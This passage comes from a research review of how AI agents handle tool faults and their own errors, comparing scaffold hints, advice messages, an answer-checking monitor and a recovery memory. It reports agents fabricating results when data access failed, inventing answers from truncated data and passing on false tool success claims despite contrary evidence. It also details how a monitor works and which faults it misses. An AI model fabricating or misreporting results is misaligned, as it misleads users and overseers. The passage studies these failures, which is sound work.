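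A working scaffold has to identify the fault before it can give that hint. Woo and colleagues built the third version into the software that runs the model, using fixed rules to recognise errors. On explicit faults in a set of 100 ToolMaze tasks, this raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the first 50 tasks in each condition, it raised the rate by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B's pass rate on cases with transient faults rose from 3 percent to 43 percent. Clean runs showed no detectable change.

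The rules gave correct guidance for only 29.8 percent of the explicit errors, wrong guidance for 3.9 percent and none for the rest. When Woo and colleagues told the agent the exact kind of every injected fault, the pass rate rose another 16.8 points for the small models and 18.5 for the large ones. They put this guidance in the tool's output, which is generally the weaker position, so accuracy seems to have mattered more than placement. A deployed scaffold can seldom identify every fault so precisely.

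On Kraishan's 24 tasks, however, the new message had no measurable effect, and telling the agent the exact fault or retrying automatically did no better. If even telling the agent the exact fault made no difference, the failure of a line about checking is weak evidence about whether agents can benefit from a warning.

In a small test with a coding agent, the data service refused access in 12 runs with two Qwen models. With the new message, the agent reported the problem every time. Without it, the agent did so in about 58 percent of runs and wrote a file of invented results in about 42 percent. Woo and colleagues did not test actions with side effects, and they warn that advice to retry such actions could cause duplicates.

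### Advice compared with another turn

A message after a failure gives the agent information, but it may also give the agent another chance to act. Sachin Gupta, who ran the GitLab tests, used a neutral control to separate these effects. When an agent tried to finish with required steps undone, one version of the scaffold listed those steps and gave advice, while the other only offered another turn. Both messages also showed the agent that the scaffold had not accepted its attempt to finish.

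An earlier experiment, which ran GPT-4o mini 144 times under each of four conditions, shows why the control matters. The last column gives the number of runs in which the model also read the required files, verified its work and returned a correctly formatted report.

| Condition | Correct final state | All requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Basic scaffold | 73 | 44 |
| One automatic retry | 96 | 72 |
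| Neutral message | 96 | 93 |
| Advice | 93 | 89 |

Complete successes rose from 44 with the basic scaffold to 89 with advice, but a neutral message did slightly better, so the content of the advice added nothing. A single automatic retry was enough to reach 96 correct final states. GPT-4o mini never succeeded in two of the six conditions, so this meant success in every run of the other four. The extra turn does not explain all of the gain from the neutral message, because in 14 of the 49 cases where only the neutral-message condition succeeded, the agent never received the message.

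The main study used new versions of the tasks, with 216 matched pairs of runs planned for each of three models. Advice changed the success rate by −8.33 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 0.00 for GPT-4.1 mini and +1.06 for GPT-4.1, compared with the neutral message. GPT-4o mini met all requirements in 124 runs with advice and 142 with the neutral message, and it succeeded in all 36 clean runs in both conditions. Its losses came from the 20 runs in which it gave up after hitting a rate limit that would have cleared within seconds. Results for the other two models are inconclusive because some runs never finished. Depending on how those runs would have ended, the true difference for GPT-4.1 could be from −4.6 to +11.1 points.

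Gupta then revised the advice to include information from the scaffold's own records. For example, if GitLab created an issue and its reply reached the scaffold but not the agent, the scaffold could tell the agent the issue's number and suggest the next step. In a test on six related tasks, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 planned runs with the revised advice and 142 of 192 with a neutral message. One run had an unknown outcome, so the gain was between 9.9 and 10.4 percentage points.

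The issue numbers may not have been important. When Gupta removed them from the advice, the agent succeeded in 47 of 48 runs with a lost reply, compared with 46 of 48 when they were included. The advice still included other facts about what had happened, and those may have been enough. The scaffold could not have supplied those facts if the reply had never reached it either.

The revised advice did not help stronger models because they already succeeded in nearly every recoverable run without it. On three familiar tasks, 84 of 96 runs were recoverable. With the neutral message, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in all 84 and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83; the outcome of the other run is unknown. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 72 with the neutral message and 82 with advice. Harder tasks might have left the stronger models room to improve.

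Poor advice can hurt even a strong model's performance. In an earlier experiment with different settings, advice lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate by 7.91 percentage points. Across 215 pairs of runs, the neutral version succeeded 17 times when the advised version failed, and the reverse never happened. All 17 cases involved bursts of server errors.

### Checking answers against tool outputs

With the previous methods, the agent itself decides whether its answer is right. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that checks the answer before the user receives it. It combines simple programs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model they describe as stronger than any of the four tested agents.

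Claude Sonnet begins supervising once an error appears. After every step, it reads the record and counts of repeated calls and consecutive errors. It looks for problems such as endless retries or drift from the original question, and can send the agent up to five corrections per run. Its instructions recommend retrying once or twice after a temporary error and trying another source when permission is denied.

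When the agent submits an answer, the monitor runs up to four checks:

1. If the answer contains no value that a program can check, the agent has to restate it.
2. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, a program recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. The monitor rejects the answer if the results differ.
3. For other answers, a program looks for the main values in the tool outputs. The monitor rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
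4. If the answer passes these checks, Claude Sonnet judges whether it addresses the question the user asked.

After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once. A mistaken rejection therefore need not ruin a correct run.

Kaynar and colleagues use programs for the first three checks because asking a model to spot made-up answers had worked badly. In an early version, the model made 118 rejections, 46 of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones. The model could not reliably identify correct answers, but a program can check whether a figure appears in a tool's output.

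The table compares the full monitor with a version that Kaynar and colleagues call "code-only". Each column covers the same kinds of faulted runs by all four agents.

| Outcome | No monitor | "Code-only" monitor | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

The "code-only" version accounts for 9.1 of the 10.7 points gained in correct answers and 3.9 of the 6.5-point fall in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues describe this version only as having the fourth check switched off and don't specify whether Claude Sonnet still supervised the agent's steps. If it did, some or even most of the gain could be due to the stronger model's corrections rather than the programs. The comparison isolates only the fourth check, which added 1.6 points to correct answers and cut fabrication by 2.6 points.

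The stronger model's help may matter, since the weaker agents gained the most. Correct answers rose from 19 to 39 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 33 to 55 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 68 to 74 percent for DeepSeek-V4. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they fell by 5.7 points while fabrication fell by 6.9. However, weaker agents also make more errors for a program to catch, which could explain their larger gains. A better test would use the programs without any supervision, and would also run Claude Sonnet on the tasks directly to see whether the combination is worth its cost.

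The monitor adds substantial computation, with an average of 6.4 model calls per run compared with the agent's 11 steps. Most of those calls were for supervision, while the final checks need at most one. Kaynar and colleagues think a better implementation could bring larger gains, because the recalculation sometimes misread the task and rejected correct answers.

The monitor helped least with truncated data, the fault for which agents most needed it. Fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent with the full monitor, and it was 40.7 percent with the "code-only" version. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data, because truncation produces no error to trigger it. The final checks often miss the problem too, because the wrong total matches the rows the agent received. The automatic retries that Mazumder and Lia tested failed on defective data for a similar reason.

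The monitor, like the agents, would have needed an independent row count to catch this fault. Wink, the system that advised coding agents at Meta, would also need an independent check to catch a fault when the agent's recent steps give no sign of trouble.

### A memory of earlier failures

Chen and colleagues gave agents the most detailed prior knowledge. Their recovery memory, which they also used during reinforcement learning, is a block of text in the prompt with three parts:

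- **Past recovery rates.** For each tool and type of error, the memory estimates how often a run succeeds after that error. It has similar estimates for switching from one tool to another.
- **A map of substitutes.** This lists which tool can replace another and warns when the replacement returns less detailed data.
- **Rules.** The agent should retry at least once, check that a substitute returned all the fields it needs, confirm every detail before an irreversible action, and hand over the task only after trying the other routes.

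The estimate of recovery uses two counts:

**estimated recovery = α ÷ (α + β)**

Here α counts the runs that recovered and β counts those that did not, each starting from a small value. Suppose an order lookup has timed out, and α is 8 and β is 12 for that fault, so the estimated recovery rate is 40 percent. If the next run with that fault recovers, α becomes 9 and the estimate rises to 43 percent. Some of the recovered runs may have succeeded without a retry, so the estimate can't be read as the success rate of retries.

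Chen and colleagues calculated the initial counts from an untrained model's runs on 937 retail tasks, then tested the memory on 402 others. The table gives success rates for the untrained models.

| Agent | Clean runs | Faults, original tools | Faults, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.3% | 33.3% | 39.4% |
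| Qwen3-8B with memory | 57.2% | 39.3% | 41.2% |

With the original tools, the memory raised the smaller model's success rate under faults by 16.8 points and its retained share from 31 to 57 percent. Reinforcement learning alone raised the success rate under faults by 6.3 points. Combining the two brought it to 40.8 percent, only about 4 points higher than with the memory alone. The larger model started with a much higher success rate under faults and gained only 6.0 points from the memory.

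After each run in this test, the scaffold also updated the memory's counts based on whether the benchmark scored the task as a success, so later runs could use earlier results. An agent in ordinary use seldom gets such reliable feedback.

Across all 1,339 retail tasks, the untrained smaller model completed 23.2 percent under faults without the memory. With the map and rules but no useful recovery estimates, it completed 33.7 percent. Adding estimates from the training tasks raised this to 37.8 percent, and updating them after every run raised it to 41.6 percent. The map and rules account for more than half of the total gain, although Chen and colleagues did not separate them from each other. The estimates alone raised success only to 24.9 percent. These figures are less reliable evidence than those from the 402 held-out tasks because the 1,339 tasks include the 937 that supplied the initial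 estimates.

Some of the advice also suits this test. Telling an agent to retry is usually sound here because the test caps repeated random faults. That advice would be less useful if most faults were permanent, as they were in the bug reports that Iannillo and colleagues collected.

The memory helped most when the agent could tell from an error message which piece of advice to use. Success rose from 6.2 to 31.2 percent in runs with server errors and from 12.4 to 32.5 percent in runs with timeouts. It rose less with partial data, from 20.6 to 29.1 percent, and with stale data, from 28.9 to 31.6 percent. With false values, it fell from 33.8 to 29.2 percent. Neither a table of substitutes nor a past recovery rate for false values is much help until the agent suspects that a value is false.

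The extra attempts also increased token use. Under faults with the original tools, the smaller model used about 110,000 tokens per task with the memory and 70,000 without it. Each new domain also needs its own map and estimates. When Chen and colleagues supplied these, success under faults rose from 30.7 to 36.6 percent on airline tasks, from 13.5 to 16.5 percent on function-calling tasks and from 19.3 to 21.1 percent on telecom tasks.

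## Can recovery rates from different studies be compared?

Recovery rates from different studies usually can't be compared, even when the faults look alike. A rate depends on which runs the researchers count, what an agent has to do to pass, whether it could have passed at all, and how many steps it gets. The table lists these choices for nine studies, eight of which appear in earlier sections. The ninth, *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), tested recovery from agents' own errors rather than injected faults.

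| Study | Fault | Could the agent recover? | Runs counted | Test | Clean baseline | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Failed call or wrong result | Yes, by stopping if no route remained | Exposed | Valid retry, switch or stop | Same tasks | 25 steps |
| Kraishan | Failed call or false value | Yes, except perhaps after losing a tool | Exposed | Same final state as a clean run | Repeated clean runs | 15 tool calls |
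| Kaynar and colleagues | Failed call or incomplete data | Yes, by another route | All planned | Correct answer | Clean runs made, rates not adjusted | 20 steps |
| *SSCBench* | False value or false success message | Yes, contrary evidence was within reach | Exposed runs that used the information | No reliance on the false information | Only cases solved clean | 30–60 steps |
| Bai and colleagues | Changed web page | Yes, people passed every milestone | All | Share of milestones passed | Same tasks | 100 steps |
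| Li and colleagues | Another agent's wrong patch | Yes, by starting again | All, averaged by task | Hidden tests pass | Same tasks, original code | Same as clean runs |
| Hu and colleagues | Agent's own earlier mistake | Not shown for every case | All starting states | All requirements met in one of three attempts | None on the same tasks | 100 further steps |
| Yee and colleagues | Altered number in a solution | Yes | All responses | Right answer | Original solution was correct | One response |
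| Dokme and colleagues | Agents' own errors | Shown for 57 of 129 errors | All planned | Error corrected, task finished, user informed | None in the main study | Varies |

Recovery rates depend on the number of attempts as well as the limit on each one. Hu and colleagues required at least one success in three attempts, while Bu and colleagues averaged the results of three attempts. An agent with a 20 percent chance of success on each independent attempt would score 49 percent under the first rule (1 − 0.8³) and 20 percent under the second.

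It isn't always clear whether recovery was possible. Kraishan writes that each fault occurred once and that later calls behaved normally, which would mean the agent could always recover. But Kraishan also describes the loss of a tool as the one fault that no retry can undo. If the tool stayed unavailable, some of the tasks with that fault may have had no solution.

### When contrary evidence arrives

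Suppose an airline's booking tool reports that it has changed a flight when it hasn't. One agent tells the customer that the change went through without checking. Another looks up the reservation, sees the old flight, and still tells the customer the same thing. Both agents passed on a false claim, but only the second ignored evidence. The first was perhaps careless not to check, but it had seen nothing that contradicted the tool.

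*SSCBench* separates these two failures. It has 120 cases of simulated retail and airline customer service, with four kinds of silent fault: a return flight moved to an earlier date, a changed payment type, the wrong option for an ordered item, and a success message for a reservation change that never happened. The researchers included a case only if they could show that an agent using its normal tools could see contrary evidence before it first used the false information. The evidence had to concern the same booking or item, come from a source at least as authoritative as the false one, and be enough to contradict the false information.

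Five models made 1,191 runs with an injected fault, and each model was tested only on cases it had solved without the fault. The next table shows how often the models relied on the false information, using one run per model and case. The last row combines the results published for each model.

| Fault | Evidence seen before first use | Evidence seen after first use | Evidence never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
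| Return flight moved earlier | 149 of 149 | No runs | No runs |
| Payment type changed | 89 of 150 | No runs | No runs |
| Wrong item option | 15 of 25 | 32 of 33 | No runs |
| Reservation change not made | 17 of 57 | 27 of 27 | 57 of 57 |

With the false success message, agents relied on the tool's claim in 101 of 141 runs, or 72 percent. In 84 of those 101 runs, they had seen no contrary evidence when they first used the claim, so the 72 percent doesn't measure how often they ignored evidence. In the 57 runs where they had seen contrary evidence, they relied on the claim 17 times, or 30 percent.

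Agents sometimes failed to recover even when they saw the evidence in time. The response that contained the altered return flight also contained the outbound flight, so an agent could see that the return date was too early, but every model accepted it in every run.

Models differed greatly in whether they checked the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna saw that it was unchanged before using the tool's claim in all 29 of its runs, and relied on the claim in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the unchanged reservation and relied on the claim in all 30 runs. Luna clearly did better, but these runs don't show how DeepSeek would have responded if it had seen the reservation.

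The wording of the tools also affected the rate. When the tools included a cue to look up the reservation again, agents did so in 61 of 115 runs and relied on the false claim in 76. After the researchers removed the cue, agents looked up the reservation again in only 18 of 115 runs and relied on the false claim in all 115. The same models and fault can therefore result in agents relying on the false claim in 66 or 100 percent of runs, depending on a detail that a summary of the study might leave out.

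Recovery rates also depend on when researchers judge the agent. In 27 runs, evidence of the missing reservation change arrived late, and the agent had abandoned the false claim by the end in 26 of them. Those 26 runs would count as recoveries if researchers tested the agent's final position, but not if they tested whether it avoided the error. Neither test would show whether the agent had reversed anything it did because of the false claim. In 17 runs, the agent relied on the claim despite earlier evidence, and it still held to the claim at the end in 14 of them.

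### Unexposed, shortened and missing runs

Kraishan excludes runs that were never exposed to the fault, which affects the recovery rate most when the fault is a missing tool. Agents recovered in 39.9 percent of the 273 exposed missing-tool runs. Including the other 111 planned runs would have raised the rate to about 47 percent if those runs had matched a clean run as often as clean runs match each other (63.3 percent).

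Kaynar and colleagues include 118 unexposed runs in their results and report correct answers in 45.6 percent of runs. Without those 118, the share would be between 42 and 48 percent, depending on how many of them ended correctly. Excluding unexposed runs matters more for truncated data, where 101 runs had no damaged data. If none of those 101 ended in fabrication, the fabrication rate in the remaining runs was 56 percent, compared with the reported 38 percent.

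Step limits turn some slow recoveries into failures. In Kraishan's study, 23.2 percent of clean runs and 31.7 percent of runs with a renamed input ended at the limit of 15 tool calls. The renamed input added an average of 1.85 calls, enough to put a run over the limit if it would otherwise have barely finished. With a higher limit, the same agent might have recovered more often.

Agents also end runs early themselves, which can make a poor agent look efficient. In one part of Dokme and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B made a median of 9 model calls per run and GPT-6.1 Sol made 12. But Llama recovered so rarely that, counting failed runs, it used 415 calls per complete recovery, compared with 21 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

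Researchers also have to decide what to do with runs that produce no usable result. *SSCBench* leaves them out, while Dokme and colleagues count them as failures. They had 63 such runs, about 1 percent of their total, including 12 in which the software for Llama 3.1 8B could not accept the recorded history. The choice can matter more in a smaller study. If an agent recovers in 40 of 50 planned runs and another five crash, its recovery rate is 80 percent if the crashes count as failures and 89 percent if they are left out. Gupta avoided the choice in the GitLab tests by reporting the range of results that the missing runs could have produced.

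### How far judges agree

Many recovery rates rely on a language model to judge each run. Researchers can test a judge by having a second one label the same runs, then calculating Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

**κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the judges agreed no more often than they would by chance.

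Kaynar and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same 216 runs in two ways. When the judges sorted the runs by type of behaviour, such as getting stuck in a retry loop or drifting away from the question, they agreed on 67 percent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.58, which implies that they would have agreed on about 21 percent by chance. When they labelled each final answer correct, fabricated or an honest failure, they agreed on 94 percent and kappa was 0.91.

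A different judge could therefore considerably change the reported share of runs that end in retry loops, but probably not the share of correct answers. The judges' agreement on the answer labels doesn't prove that the labels are right, since both judges are Claude models and may make the same mistakes. The answer labels also don't show why an agent failed, which the behaviour categories were meant to show.

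Kraishan found a similar difference in agreement between a judge model and a person. Kappa was 0.47 when they decided whether an agent had ignored a problem, acknowledged it or explained it away, and 0.69 when they decided only whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

People can agree on how an agent behaved if they have precise rules. In *SSCBench*, three reviewers who applied detailed definitions agreed almost perfectly on whether an agent had relied on false information (multi-rater kappa of 0.97). Automated judges did worse, and one of the more accurate ones wrongly reported reliance in 16 of 30 runs where the agent had received false information but not relied on it.

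### Injected faults and agents' own errors

To collect errors that nobody had injected, Dokme and colleagues ran ten open-weight models on tasks from three benchmarks covering customer service, function calling and everyday applications. Software compared each agent's changes with a reference solution and flagged possible errors. After further checks, the researchers had 129 starting states, each saved just after an error that still needed correcting. In one, an agent had switched on data roaming for the wrong phone line, and the tool had returned a success message.

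Twelve models then made 5,760 attempts to continue from these states, under four conditions:

- no help
- a notice that an earlier action had been a mistake
- the location of that action
- repair guidance, which described the error, gave a verified way to undo it where one was known, and explained when to involve the user

For a complete recovery, the agent had to correct the error, finish the task and leave protected data intact. In customer-service tasks, it also had to meet the user's goal, follow the company's policy, make no false claims and tell the user about the error. The table shows the results for GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model, and for all twelve models together. GPT-6.1 Sol attempted 75 of the 129 starting states because it did not run the everyday applications.

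| Help | GPT-6.1 Sol: corrected | GPT-6.1 Sol: complete recovery | All models: corrected | All models: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair guidance | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

Telling most models where the error was helped almost not at all. Even with guidance on how to repair the error, they often corrected it without finishing the task. In customer service, Llama 3.3 70B corrected 10 of 38 errors with guidance but fully recovered from none of them.

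These rates depend heavily on which errors are counted and how success is defined. With repair guidance, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered from 20 of 75 errors, or 27 percent. All 20 were among the 37 errors that Dokme and colleagues had already shown how to fix, so the rate for that group was 54 percent. In customer service without help, the model passed the benchmark's original test of task success in 18 of 38 runs but recovered completely in only 8. Across the models that ran the everyday applications, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error, such as a duplicate payment, in place.

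Rules about informing the user can change the recovery rate even more. In a separate test on 18 fixable customer-service errors, with three runs each, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered in 32 of 54 runs when it knew where the error was. It usually corrected the error first and told the user afterwards. Only 2 of the 32 recoveries would have counted under a stricter rule that required it to explain the error and get the user's agreement before correcting it.

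In one of Gupta's GitLab tests, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in nearly every recoverable run. Gupta's faults mostly refused or interrupted a request, so the agent could try again or find another route. In Dokme and colleagues' study, the errors had already changed the environment, usually without an error message, and the agent had to find and reverse the change. High recovery on tests like Gupta's therefore gives little assurance about errors like those in Dokme and colleagues' study. The difference between the two results also doesn't measure the effect of injection, because the studies involved different kinds of faults.

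Dokme and colleagues also proved that 15 of those errors were impossible to fix. They demonstrated a fix for 57 and could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable. They deliberately varied the sample, taking at most two errors from each task, so its recovery rates don't show how often agents recover from the errors they make in ordinary use.

Most models in this study took over from a different model, so they were not correcting their own errors. If the history and environment are the same, a model taking over faces the same task whether another model or an experimenter switched on roaming for the wrong line. An injected fault can therefore represent a natural error if it has the same content and consequences. Dokme and colleagues point out that most recovery benchmarks instead inject failures that are immediately obvious.

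None of the nine studies tests the same models on matched injected and natural errors, so they can't show whether the models that recover best from injected errors also recover best from natural ones.

### Comparisons within one study

A comparison is more reliable when researchers change one condition and keep the tasks, models and scoring the same. Some comparisons within a single study don't meet this standard. Kaynar and colleagues used each fault only on tasks where it made sense, so their rate for denied permission comes from 24 tasks and their rate for truncated data from 27. In Kraishan's study, missing tools and timeouts also differed in timing and exposure.

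Some comparisons avoid these problems:

- **Explicit and silent faults.** Zhu and colleagues gave every model the same tasks with both kinds of fault, and all nine recovered less often on average when the faults were silent. Kraishan's timeouts and false values also had the same median timing and nearly the same exposure, so neither explains why agents noticed the false values less often.
- **The content of a faulty response.** When Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the tool returned, agents fabricated more answers after partial data than after an error message.
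- **Original code and a wrong patch.** Every agent that Li and colleagues tested did worse with the patch, on the same tasks and budget.
- **Repair guidance.** Dokme and colleagues restored the same state with and without guidance. Guidance raised the share of errors corrected by 10.0 percentage points in customer service (95 percent interval 5.7 to 14.9), 13.7 in function calling (6.8 to 21.2) and 3.3 in everyday applications (0.8 to 6.2). Complete recoveries rose by only 2.0, 6.8 and 2.1 points.
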